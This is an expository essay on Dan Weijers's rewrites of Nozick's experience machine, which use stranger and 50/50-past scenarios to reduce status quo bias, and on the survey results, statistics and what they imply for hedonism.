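# Weijers's Stranger Scenarios: Rewriting Nozick's Experience Machine to Reduce Status Quo Bias

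## Nozick's experience machine and the case for rewriting it

The experience machine is a thought experiment about well-being, or how good a life is for the person living it, as distinct from how moral or useful that life is. The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in 1974. For decades, philosophers used it as the standard refutation of hedonism, the view that well-being ultimately depends only on pleasure and pain. Around 2010, a few philosophers began surveying students about versions of the case, and the answers did not fit this use well. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) rewrote the case so that people judge for a stranger who has already spent half his life in a machine. With this version, a large majority no longer favored reality.

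### The machine of 1974 and the machine of 1989

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out for ten minutes or ten hours between periods to choose the next set. While in the tank, you don't know you are there. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

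Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in, and gave three reasons. The first is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. The second is that we want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has been in the tank for a long time is not brave, kind or witty, only "an indeterminate blob". The third is that the machine confines us to a world made by people, with no contact with anything deeper. He then imagined further machines that would supply what the first one lacks. One turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and another produces in the world whatever results you would have produced. He thought something would still be missing, and suggested that we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

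Nozick returned to the case in *The Examined Life* (1989) and changed several details. You now enter for the rest of your life, with no breaks, and you forget having entered. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Anyone who fears boredom can add a random device that supplies uncertainty. He also ruled out comparisons with dire alternatives such as a life of torture. He wanted to know whether the machine offers the very best life, or one tied for best.

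A hedonist could refuse the 1974 machine on hedonist grounds, because waking up every two years to discover the truth might be miserable. For that reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers the 1989 version, which compares one whole life with another. Weijers nonetheless started from the 1974 case, and "Nozick's scenario" below always means that case, in which the reader decides whether to plug in.

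### From a preference to a refutation

Nozick's experience machine is best known as an objection to hedonism, but it threatens internalist mental state theories in general. These are theories on which only how experiences feel from the inside affects well-being. They include standard hedonism and the view that your life goes better when you believe you are getting what you want, whether or not you are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who hold these theories can agree that winning a Nobel Prize is good for you, as long as the benefit comes entirely from the prize's effect on your experience. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, notes that many philosophers believe Nozick's example refutes all internalist mental state theories at once. The machine does not threaten the few forms of hedonism that are not internalist, such as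 Fred Feldman's proposal to adjust the value of a pleasure for truth.

How does one get from "I wouldn't plug in" to "hedonism is false"? The quick way is to say that most people value reality, so reality must be good for them. That doesn't follow. Most people value wealth too, and someone who doesn't care about wealth need not be making a mistake. A more careful version treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: you observe something, look for the hypothesis that best accounts for it, and believe that hypothesis. Weijers and Vanessa Schouten set the argument out this way in 2013, and Weijers and Nicholls (2018) repeat it premise by premise. Slightly shortened, it runs:

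1. Judged from the inside, a life in the machine would be much better than a life in reality.
2. Told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of that preference is that reality matters to these people in itself.
4. The best explanation of reality's mattering to them in itself is that reality is good for people in itself.
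5. If internalist hedonism is true, only the felt quality of pleasure and pain is good or bad for anyone in itself.
6. So it is rational to believe that internalist hedonism is false.

Nozick stipulates that life in the machine feels better, and the premise about what hedonism implies is true by definition. The step from what matters to people to what is good for them is philosophical, and surveys can't settle it because people can care about the wrong things. Weijers and Nicholls grant this, but reply that ethics has to rely on intuitions about value at some stage, and that the vast majority of reasonable people is "an arbitrary but useful standard".

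Surveys can test the remaining two claims. The first is that most people prefer reality. If that majority disappears once researchers fix flaws in the scenario, there is no majority preference left to explain. The second is that the best explanation of the preference is that reality matters in itself. Researchers can test this by changing a feature of the scenario that should be irrelevant if people are responding to reality, while keeping the choice between reality and the machine. If the answers change, people were responding at least partly to that feature.

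### A preference for what one already has

Nozick's scenario came under suspicion because its readers start in reality and have to leave it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and they illustrate it with a well-known experiment. Students filled out a short questionnaire and then received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, which they could swap for the other gift by holding up a card reading "Trade". Because the gifts were assigned at random, about half of the students should have received the one they liked less, yet about 90% kept what they had.

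The definition counts a preference for the status quo as bias only if it is inappropriate. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and it isn't irrational to keep something you are fond of. They put more weight on evidence that fondness is less likely to explain, such as a case in which Californian electricity customers chose among six mixes of price and reliability. Around 60% of those with reliable, expensive power chose the mix they already had, as did around 58% of those with cheap, unreliable power. Under 6% of either group wanted the other group's mix.

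Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, applied this to the experience machine. Nozick asks readers to give up the life they know for an unfamiliar one that is supposedly better. Psychologists find that people give a prospective gain only about half the weight of an equal loss, so the machine would have to offer about twice what it takes away before the swap looked even. Weijers also thinks that gut feelings about the machine draw on people's experience of computers crashing. Such caution would be sensible in real life, but it is a distraction in this thought experiment because Nozick stipulates that the machine works.

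Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to check for status quo bias in debates about human enhancement. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. If they think lowering it would be bad too, they are committed to saying that the present level is about the best available, and they owe a reason why. When a quantity can take many values, only a few of them will be better than everything nearby, so it would be a coincidence if the actual value were one of those few. Failing to give a reason is grounds for suspecting bias but does not prove it. People can also meet the challenge, for instance by pointing to transition costs or risks.

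The experience machine fits this test only loosely. Nozick offers two options with no range of values between them, so the argument that the current value is rarely the best one doesn't apply. Reversing the question still works, though: people can be asked to imagine that they already live in the machine, to see whether they still choose reality.

### Turning the machine round

Adam Kolber had suggested this in 1994, well before the reversal test had a name. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked whether you would get off an experience machine you were already connected to if doing so meant losing a lot of pleasure. The choice is between pleasure and reality, as in Nozick's scenario, and only the starting point is different. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should want to get off Kolber's.

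Weijers's own first attempt, in a paper accepted in 2011, was a scenario he called the Trip to Reality. You are at a conference on the experience machine when someone tells you that you are in one. She offers you two pills. You take the blue one out of curiosity and wake up in a reality much like the world you know, only a little duller. Nearly all your friends and family are either in machines themselves or don't exist. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realize he isn't the man you know as Dad. You must now decide whether to take the red pill, which would send you back to the machine and erase your memory of the trip.

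Weijers reports that "dramatically more people" choose the machine here than in Nozick's scenario, though this was his impression from presenting the two cases, and he gives no count. The story also changes a lot at once, since reality is less pleasant and the people you love are missing from it. Weijers argues that all the important differences concern the status quo, meaning what we have and know. An anonymous reviewer suggested that going back to the people you know might be perfectly rational. Weijers agreed, but replied that this suits the hedonist just as well, because if it can be rational to prefer the life you have experienced over a real one, Nozick's case no longer shows that reality is what counts.

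Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, provided proper numbers in a 2010 article, "If you like it, does it matter if it's real?" Ross (2022) quotes his vignette at length in *A Response to The Experience Machine*. In the vignette, the doorbell gets you out of bed on a Saturday morning, and a tall man in a black jacket and sunglasses introduces himself as Mr. Smith. He says that neurophysiologists have made a terrible mistake and plugged your brain into an experience machine meant for somebody else, and that everything you have experienced so far has come from a computer program. You can stay connected and they will remove your memory of this conversation, or you can go back to your real life.

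One group of students read only that. For a second group, De Brigard added that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and for a third, that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, his participants were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that each group had 24 students. In a follow-up, De Brigard ran the plain vignette again with an added warning that life outside was not at all like the life the reader had experienced so far.

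| What the vignette adds about real life | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| Prisoner in West Virginia | 13% (3 of 24) | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| "Not at all like" life so far (follow-up) | 41% | 59% |

The prison figure is the most striking, but it is weak evidence about bias, because someone who cares a great deal about reality might still not want to live in a prison. It is also the kind of dire alternative that Nozick had excluded in 1989. The Monaco result is much harder for Nozick to explain, because half of those students turned down a real life that sounds very pleasant. As Weijers (2019) summarises it in *There's No Place Like Home*, De Brigard's explanation is that people want pleasure and also want things to stay as they are. Both wishes favour the machine in the prison vignette, but they conflict in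 the Monaco vignette, and the group splits. When the vignette doesn't describe the real life, some readers may assume that it will be much like their present one, and the warning in the follow-up removes that reassurance. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, again points to status quo bias, now alongside aversion to risk.

Groups of 24 are too small to support strong conclusions, a point Basil Smith later made along with others. The difference between 54% and 50% is one student, and when a group that small splits evenly, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. De Brigard also didn't give anyone Nozick's scenario, so his study has no baseline. Weijers later supplied one by surveying first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario chose reality. That is a far larger share than the 3 out of 24 in De Brigard's study,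 but Weijers noted that nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the different samples and conditions.

The main problem is the design, which a bigger sample would not have fixed. As Rowland (2017) says in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, following Weijers, the experience machine is the status quo in these reversed cases. De Brigard stopped the bias from favouring reality but made it favour the machine instead. The same is true of Kolber's case and the Trip to Reality, so when Weijers complained that the existing alternatives to Nozick's scenario also suffer from status quo bias, he was criticising his own earlier work too. Someone who strongly prefers the familiar will refuse both Nozick's machine and Mr. Smith's way out, whether they slightly prefer reality or slightly prefer pleasure. Reversing the case can expose the bias, but it can't show which of these slight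 preferences is more common, and hedonism's critics and defenders need to know that. To find out, the story has to be about someone who is familiar with neither life.

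## The Stranger scenarios and how people answered them

Weijers developed his new scenario in stages. He removed the distractions he saw in Nozick's scenario, then made the choice about someone other than the reader, and then gave that person a past split evenly between reality and the machine. A different group of students read each version, so their answers can be compared to see how they differed after each change.

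### The survey

Weijers, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, ran the survey on August 15, 2012, in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. As he explains in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, he handed out the survey sheets at the start of two lectures and at the end of the other two. Each sheet had one of seven experience machine scenarios, and the table below gives the results for six of them. Students chose between the machine and reality and briefly explained their choice. They also gave their gender for a separate research project.

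Each student answered only one scenario, and Weijers excluded anyone who had answered an earlier version in a previous experiment. Hardly any of the students knew him. He told them that taking part was voluntary and anonymous and would not affect their grades, but otherwise didn't talk to them before or during the survey.

Each student read only one scenario, so the survey compares groups of students and can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Differences between the groups are evidence of the scenarios' effect only if the groups were otherwise alike. Weijers did check whether marketing and philosophy students answered differently, and found no statistically significant difference on any scenario.

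All the respondents were students, though, and students might care less about reality than other people do. Weijers responds by comparing two earlier studies. Basil Smith had tested a reversed scenario on people of varied backgrounds in two countries, and 71% of them preferred the machine, compared with 59% of the students in De Brigard's similar follow-up. Weijers thinks most of that gap might come from Smith's wording, which put more stress on having to start life anew in reality. The comparison offers some reassurance that students aren't unusual, but it uses only one pair of scenarios, and a 12-point gap is not small compared with the differences Weijers himself found.

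### Why students refused Nozick's machine

Of 79 students, 66 refused the machine in Nozick's scenario. Weijers sorted their reasons to look for ones that had little to do with the value of reality.

The largest category was imaginative resistance, the failure to accept what a thought experiment stipulates. It accounted for about 34% of the refusals, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Typical cases are worries that the machine will malfunction or won't be as blissful as promised. Weijers also counted answers that overlooked how unpredictable and surprising the experiences would seem to someone inside. Some students wrote that they couldn't plug in because they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick says other people can plug in too and don't need looking after.

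Nozick's wording may partly explain that last case. Weijers argued in his earlier paper that Nozick should not have told readers their families could plug in too, because a reader may reasonably not want to force such an important decision on a whole family. He thought it would have been better to tell readers to ignore their obligations to others.

Another 9% of those who refused objected to the breaks. One typical answer was that "getting out every two years would be depressing". These students understood the scenario, but a hedonist could give the same answer, so it doesn't show whether they value reality.

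Weijers attributed about 10% of the refusals to overactive imagination, meaning that the students had exaggerated part of the story or added something Nozick didn't intend. His example is the complaint that the machine "seems scary or unnatural". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unfair, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing it. A student who calls the machine "unnatural" may be making Nozick's point that it confines us to a world made by people.

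The objection seems right about "unnatural" but less convincing about "scary". Fear of a machine that works perfectly and does you no harm is hard to count as a judgment about well-being. The encyclopedia itself finds it plausible that fear of technology distorts some answers, and suggests that *The Matrix* has made this more likely. The machines in that film have enslaved humanity, so a reader thinking of it may be refusing to be exploited. In any case, 10% of the refusals is only six or seven students, and reclassifying all of them would make little difference.

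Another, more general worry about sorting people's reasons is that people often don't know why they made a judgment and come up with an explanation afterwards. Weijers accepts this, but replies that his students' reasons match the ones philosophers had predicted, and that students who invented a reason might be partly offset by students who had one of these reasons but couldn't put it into words. He adds that anyone who thinks nearly all such explanations are invented can ignore them and look only at how the choices change between scenarios.

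Taken at face value, the three categories of reasons together cover about half of the refusals. If we exclude them all, a little over 30 refusals remain against the 13 students who accepted the machine, so a smaller majority, around 70%, would still choose reality. Weijers's figures also don't seem peculiar to his sample. The encyclopedia reports that a 2018 study by Löhr found imaginative resistance or overactive imagination in 39% of the laypeople who chose reality and in 46% of the philosophers. The matching figure for Weijers's students is about 44%.

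### The same choice with fewer distractions

In the Self scenario you still choose for yourself, but Weijers rewrote the offer to address these complaints. The place in the machine is now permanent, with no breaks every two years. You have tried a machine before, and you remember that the experiences were varied and far more enjoyable than your usual ones. This makes it harder to doubt that the machine works as described, or to imagine that life inside would be dull.

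Weijers presented a later version, with much the same wording, in full at a workshop in 2018. In it, the year is 2062, and you are riding a hovertube to town when you have to decide whether to accept a permanent spot. You will never get another offer, and your life will be equally long either way. You are to assume that the machines always work perfectly, and to ignore how your choice might affect your family, friends, other dependents, and society in general.

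The final question also differs from Nozick's. Nozick asks whether you would plug in, and you could say no for many reasons, including moral ones. In the 2018 version, Weijers limits the question to well-being by asking what is the best thing for you to do "for yourself".

In the 2012 survey, 34.2% of the students who read the Self scenario chose the machine, about twice the share for Nozick's scenario. Nearly two thirds chose reality, close to the roughly 70% that rem(ains after excluding the suspect answers to Nozick's scenario. We would expect this if the rewriting removed the distractions behind those answers and did little else. But Weijers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the permanent place, the earlier trial or some other change caused the increase.

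Unlike the Self scenario, the 2018 version makes life in the machine free of health and disability problems, and each machine serves only one person, who meets improved versions of their favorite people instead of the real ones. Weijers gave it to 140 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 42% said they should accept the spot. He called the scenario "basically a clean version of Nozick's original" and thought the figure was already a problem for people who use the machine to argue against hedonism.

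### Choosing for somebody else

In the Self scenario, readers must still decide whether to give up the life they know. If they are attached to that life because it is theirs, better instructions about reliability and family won't reduce their status quo bias much. Weijers therefore wrote the Stranger scenario, in which readers judge whether a stranger named Boris should accept a permanent place in the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea is that we tend to decide more rationally the more detached we are from the person we are deciding for.

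With that change, 43 of 82 students (52.4%) chose the machine. This is 18 percentage points more than in the Self scenario, where a majority chose reality.

Weijers also tested two scenarios about people closer to the reader than a stranger. The Cousin scenario changes just one sentence of the Stranger scenario, to make Boris the reader's cousin, and 45.5% of respondents chose the machine for him. In the Friend scenario, the offer goes to an unnamed friend. Weijers adds that the reader would never actually tell the friend their opinion, presumably so that readers don't worry about persuading a friend to choose the machine. In this scenario, 43.2% chose the machine.

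Support for the machine rose as the person in the scenario became more distant from the respondent. The order of the friend and the cousin shouldn't count for much, though, because the difference between them comes to roughly two students if those groups were about as large as the others. The difference between oneself and a stranger is much larger, and the results for the friend and the cousin fall between those two.

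### Half a life in each

The Stranger scenario still leaves room for status quo bias. Boris has been offered the machine, and staying in reality would keep his life as it is. Readers who dislike change could recommend staying for that reason, even though their own lives are not affected.

Weijers's solution was the Stranger No Status Quo scenario (Stranger NSQ), which Rowland reprints in full. In it, Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, alternating between them without noticing. He now has to choose one for good. Either choice means giving up part of the life he has had, so neither option simply preserves the status quo.

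The stranger had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the half of his life he spent in the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in the half he spent in reality. As in Nozick's scenario, the choice is between more pleasure in the machine and something else in reality, so a hedonist would clearly choose the machine.

In the scenario, you have also tried a machine yourself and know that it provides "an unpredictable rollercoaster ride of remarkable experiences". You seemed to be making your own decisions, and you sometimes faced hardship, such as grief or the struggle to reach a goal, but you weren't really doing any of it. While you were inside, you didn't know that a machine was involved. In an earlier survey, Weijers had told readers that they still made autonomous decisions in the machine. The new wording is fairer to Nozick, because people who really made their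 own decisions in the machine would keep part of what he thought they would lose.

Weijers then removes several other reasons for favoring one option. Boris will live equally long in either case. He won't remember choosing and will believe he is in reality, so knowing that he is in a machine won't make him miserable. Readers also learn that his life will be very different from their own, whichever option he takes. Otherwise, a reader who hears only "real life" may picture the life they already have, as some of De Brigard's readers may have done, and favor that life when choosing for Boris.

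Finally, students were told to ignore the effects on Boris's family, friends, dependents and society, and to assume that the machines always work perfectly. They then ticked either the machine life or the real life as the best thing for Boris to choose for himself, and briefly explained why. There was no box for "it makes no difference", so an undecided student had to choose one or leave the question blank.

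Of the 77 students who read this version, 42 (54.5%) chose the machine. Rowland reports 82 respondents, but that is the size of the group that read the Stranger scenario. Weijers gives 77 in the notes to the article, and no whole number of students out of 82 comes to 54.5%.

| Scenario | What changes | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's | Baseline: you choose for yourself, with breaks every two years | 16.5% (13 of 79) |
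| Self | You still choose for yourself, with the distractions reduced | 34.2% |
| Friend | The choice is about a friend | 43.2% |
| Cousin | The choice is about your cousin Boris | 45.5% |
| Stranger | The choice is about a stranger named Boris | 52.4% (43 of 82) |
| Stranger NSQ | Boris has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality | 54.5% (42 of 77) |

In the last result, 42 students chose the machine and 35 did not. This does not reliably show a majority for the machine, because with a group of that size the true percentage could plausibly be anywhere from the low 40s to the mid 60s. But it is clearly higher than in Nozick's scenario, where only about one student in six chose the machine.

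The Stranger NSQ scenario is long and complicated, so some students might have ticked a box without following the story. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers checks this by counting explanations that contained no useful information. Eleven of the 77 students (about 14%) gave such an explanation, almost the same share as for Nozick's scenario. (The article also gives 11 of 77 for Nozick's scenario, probably by mistake, since 79 students answered it.) This suggests that the new version wasn't much more confusing than the old one, but the check is crude, because a student can misread a story and still write an informative reason.

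The wording might also favor the machine in ways Weijers didn't intend. Readers learn a lot about how exciting the machine is, but almost nothing about Boris's real life except that it contained most of his worst moments. Weijers says it is quite possible that his new scenarios introduced biases that Nozick's didn't have, and he calls Stranger NSQ only "relatively bias-free".

Cleaning up the scenario raised the share of participants choosing the machine by about 18 percentage points, and moving the choice from oneself to a stranger raised it by about another 18. Giving Boris a past with no status quo added only about two, which is a little surprising because that change targets status quo bias most directly.

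## Whether status quo bias explains the change in answers

Support for the machine was 38 percentage points higher in Stranger NSQ than in Nozick's scenario. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these two results, along with De Brigard's, and concludes that status quo bias is the best explanation. But Weijers made three changes between the two scenarios, and the first, the clean-up, mostly addressed worries about broken machines, neglected families and depressing breaks. It may also have reduced status quo bias, since it told readers that they had already tried a machine, which could make the machine seem more familiar. Status quo bias is therefore needed mainly to explain the 20 or so points added after the clean-up.

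### The size of each step

In the notes to *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers gives a one-tailed p-value for each step, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in the predicted direction, if changing the scenario had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The table also gives a 95% interval for each step, which is roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. The first two intervals assume that about 79 students read the Self scenario.

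| Change | Rise in support for the machine | 95% interval | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up the scenario | 18 points | 4 to 31 | 0.008 |
| Choosing for a stranger | 18 points | 3 to 33 | 0.015 |
| Giving the stranger a 50/50 past | 2 points | −13 to 18 | 0.457 |

The first two changes very probably made a difference. A two-tailed test, which also counts equally large differences in the opposite direction, would roughly double their p-values and still leave both below 0.05. The 50/50 past had no detectable effect, but it may still have had one. With about 80 students per group, a change that shifts answers by 10 or 15 points can easily produce the same result as a change that has no effect.

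In Stranger NSQ, 42 of 77 students (54.5%) chose the machine, and this estimate is just as imprecise. Its standard error is √(0.545 × 0.455 / 77), or about 5.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 66%.

Weijers had also tested the 50/50 past in 2011, on first-year philosophy and business students at the same university. Of 124 students, 75 (60.5%) chose the machine for a Boris with a 50/50 past, compared with 45 of 93 (48.4%) for an ordinary Boris. The 12-point gap has a one-tailed p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and a two-tailed p-value of about 0.1.

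The only relevant difference in wording was that the 2011 scenarios included the claim that people in the machine still made their own decisions. This claim should make the machine more attractive, but it appeared in both 2011 scenarios, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap between them was larger. Support for the machine in the ordinary Stranger scenario was also slightly lower in 2011 than in 2012, although the wording should have raised it.

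The two surveys found gaps of 12 and 2 points, each with a margin of error of at least 13 points, so both could easily come from the same true effect. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise survey, gives an estimated effect of about 8 points, with an interval from −2 to 18. The best guess is that the 50/50 past has a modest effect, but it may have none.

In workshop slides from 2018, Weijers gives different figures again, under the heading "2011/2014". The steps are 16, 12 and 12 points, for a total of 40. The last step is the same size as in the 2011 survey, but its p-value is 0.025 instead of 0.051. Because the p-value is about half as large, this might be a mix-up between one-tailed and two-tailed tests, but Weijers doesn't explain it in the slides.

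On the slides, removing Boris's status quo changes answers as much as making him a stranger does, but in the published survey it changes them only about a ninth as much. Weijers writes that status quo bias "seems important (?25%?)", presumably adding the two 12-point steps together. His question marks seem justified, because the estimate counts the whole stranger step as status quo bias, and the published survey gives little independent support for that.

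### Reading the p-values

In his notes, Weijers also treats each p-value as a measure of how confident we can be that the difference is not due to chance. He infers nearly 99% confidence from 0.015 and nearly 55% from 0.457. This is a common mistake. Calculating a p-value requires assuming that the change had no effect, so the p-value can't be the probability that this assumption is true.

If a change of scenario does nothing, the one-tailed p-value will fall above 0.5 about as often as below it, so a value of 0.457 would be unsurprising. But on Weijers's reading, 0.457 would mean that the change was slightly more likely than not to have worked.

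The chance that a result is a fluke also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand. Suppose researchers test 100 changes of wording, and only 10 make any difference. A good test might detect 8 of those 10. It would also give a p-value below 0.05 for four or five of the 90 useless changes (about 5%). More than a third of the significant results would then be flukes, although Weijers's reading implies a risk of 5% or less for each. Weijers had good reasons to expect that choosing for a stranger would matter, so that effect is probably real, but the figure of 99% doesn't follow.

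### Losing the people you know

Even if people prefer their current life, this counts as status quo bias only if the preference is inappropriate. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that it often isn't. Someone who swaps one life for another loses particular people and a particular place, and it is rational to want to keep what you value.

Smith tested this with reversed scenarios in which the real life and the machine life feel equally good. Weijers describes two versions in slides from 2019. In one, you have to start again in reality, forming new relationships and getting used to a new place. In the other, reality contains recreated versions of the people and things you know, so you lose nothing.

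Weijers first replied in the notes to *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*. He agreed that the loss of relationships may make status quo bias look considerably stronger in De Brigard's results than it is, but thought that a non-negligible bias would remain. By 2019, he accepted that Smith's explanation also works for his own studies, and left open whether people were showing a bias or a rational attachment to people and places.

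Smith's explanation could work through the loss of friends. In the Self scenario, taking the permanent place means leaving your real friends. Readers who judge for Boris have never met his friends, so they may give less weight to his losing them. A Boris with a 50/50 past will also lose some of the people he knows whichever life he chooses. Weijers told readers to ignore how family and friends might be affected, but that covers only the effects on those people, so readers could still count what they or Boris would lose.

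Weijers examined this by comparing his 2018 online survey, in which 42% accepted a place in the machine, with a second survey of 101 people. In the second, he added to the scenario that all your family, friends and dependents have accepted places in machines of their own. You will have no more contact with them in reality or in a machine, but if you plug in, you will experience being with improved versions of them. This time 68% accepted. The 26-point difference is much too large to be due to chance.

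The share of people who chose reality fell from 58% to 32%, and Weijers concluded from this that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But the number of people who choose something doesn't measure how much they value it. If many people were nearly undecided, a small loss could have changed their answers.

The surveys also don't distinguish Smith's explanation from status quo bias. Once everyone you know has left, people attached to their families have less reason to stay in reality, but so do people attached to the status quo, because staying no longer preserves the life they had. Hedonists also have more reason to leave, because a lonely reality is less pleasant. Some respondents may have taken their family's decision as a sign that the machine is a good choice.

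In 2019, Weijers proposed a case that would distinguish between some of these possibilities, though only as a thought experiment. Every other human is gone, and you can either stay in your familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates your old relationships, with equal pleasure either way. Weijers expected people to choose the simulated relationships. If he is right, people want to go on experiencing their relationships even when the other people are gone. The machine can supply that experience, and Weijers thinks this may determine whether the preference is a bias.

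The first online survey also allows a rough check on status quo bias. If attachment to the familiar makes people refuse the machine, people who like predictability should refuse it more often. Weijers measured this trait along with many others, but it wasn't among the three things that predicted accepting the machine in his statistical model, which were interest in virtual reality, feeling depressed during the past week, and closed-mindedness. One would expect closed-minded people to be more attached to what they know, so they too should have refused more often.

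This is weak evidence, since Weijers did not correct for the number of traits he tried and called the exercise "fishing". In addition, depression and interest in virtual reality did not predict the answers in the second survey. Still, these results do not support the status quo explanation.

Smith objected more generally that people filling in any such survey can't take on the state of mind of someone who really faces the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, because calm readers are probably better judges of what is good for them than people swayed by strong feelings. That seems a fair reply if the surveys are about well-being, but they would be a poor guide to how many people would actually plug in.

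### Why a stranger might be different

Moving the choice to a stranger may have removed something other than status quo bias. Geist (2024), in *Is the Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, lists distorting factors that the philosopher Guido Löhr drew from earlier studies. Self-other bias, a tendency to answer differently for oneself and for a stranger, appears there as a separate factor from status quo bias.

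The distinction matters because Boris has his own status quo in the ordinary Stranger scenario. If readers disliked change in general, they should have been reluctant to change his life too, and giving him a 50/50 past should have made a large difference. If they disliked change only in their own lives, making the choice about a stranger should have removed most of the bias, and the 50/50 past should have made little further difference.

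The second possibility fits the 2012 results well, but so does any other reason people might have for treating strangers differently from themselves. A useful test would be a scenario in which the reader, rather than Boris, has spent half their life in an experience machine and half in reality. Neither option would then be the status quo, and readers would still be choosing for themselves.

One such reason is that readers may picture the stranger as badly off. A reviewer raised this with Löhr, arguing that someone who values both pleasure and reality could still recommend the machine to a stranger with little pleasure to look forward to in reality. Löhr replied that the scenario describes a typical person who isn't suffering, so readers who imagined otherwise had misread the story or added to it.

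This reply is about how people should read the scenario, but the worry is that they may not have read it that way. Many of Weijers's students had failed to accept what Nozick stipulated. The worry applies more strongly to Stranger NSQ, because that scenario places nearly all of Boris's worst experiences in reality.

The evidence is mixed on whether a bleak alternative makes the machine more attractive. In Hindriks and Douven's 2018 test of a short version of Nozick's case, 29% of people would plug in. This is well above Weijers's 16.5% for a similar offer, which gives some idea of how much answers vary between studies. When the machine would instead save people from a future of almost entirely unpleasant experiences, 26% would plug in. If a miserable future doesn't make people more willing to enter, a vague impression that Boris is unhappy shouldn't matter much either. However, nearly everyone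 who read De Brigard's prison vignette stayed in the machine, which suggests that a bleak alternative does make a difference.

People may also be more willing to take risks for someone else. Both Weijers in his earlier paper and De Brigard in his 2025 chapter mention caution about risk as well as attachment to the familiar. Readers who suspect that the machine won't be as good as promised may refuse it for themselves but recommend it to Boris, because they won't suffer if it goes wrong.

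If this is what happened, the answers to Nozick's scenario are still distorted, because the machine carries no such risk in the story. Whether the distortion comes from risk aversion or status quo bias makes little difference to Weijers's argument. Smith's explanation threatens the argument more, because wanting to keep the people you love may be a good reason to refuse.

In his chapter, De Brigard also discusses existing virtual environments such as Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning and fulfillment in simulated experiences. This suggests that people can value a simulated life highly. But Second Life users know they are in a simulation, can log off, and meet other real people there, so their behavior is weak evidence about why anyone refuses Nozick's machine.

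### Philosophers and the experience pill

Löhr gave several versions of the case to philosophers and laypeople to test whether philosophers are better at resisting bias, in which case perhaps only their answers should count. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions and about as likely as the laypeople to overlook what the story stipulates. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Geist reports that a significant minority of the philosophers gave inconsistent answers. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers may also have a bias that laypeople lack, because they have long learned from textbooks that one should not enter the machine.

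This is good evidence that philosophical training offers little protection against whatever changes the answers. But the answers were inconsistent only if the different versions amount to the same question. A philosopher who would stay in reality for her husband's company but advise a stranger to plug in contradicts herself only if that company makes no difference to how good her own life is, and Smith would say that it does make a difference.

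Hindriks and Douven ran into a similar difficulty when they replaced the machine with a pill that makes nearly all your experiences pleasurable for the rest of your life. They found that 53% of people would take the pill, while 29% would enter the machine. This difference doesn't show that people object to disruption more than to losing reality, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the pill doesn't change how you perceive the world. You give up feelings that suit the situation, such as grief at a funeral, but you keep your contact with reality, your family and your home. You could therefore take the pill and refuse the machine without being biased.

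## What the answers show about hedonism

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers concludes that Stranger NSQ gives no strong evidence for or against internalist mental state theories. He recommends it over the earlier scenarios to anyone who wants to test these theories with an experience machine.

The best-explanation argument against hedonism depends on a vast majority choosing reality, and there was no such majority in Stranger NSQ. But the result doesn't confirm hedonism either. A consistent hedonist who accepted the story would always choose the more enjoyable life in the machine, yet about 45% of the students didn't. Some of them may have misread the story or still been biased, but a hedonist would have to explain nearly all of their answers this way.

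One could argue that the 45% is still evidence against hedonism, though weak. If almost half of the readers think reality is worth giving up a lot of pleasure for, that seems to be some reason to think reality is worth something. Geist similarly concedes that the experience machine gives a weak reason to reject theories on which only experiences matter.

### Choosing the machine while valuing reality

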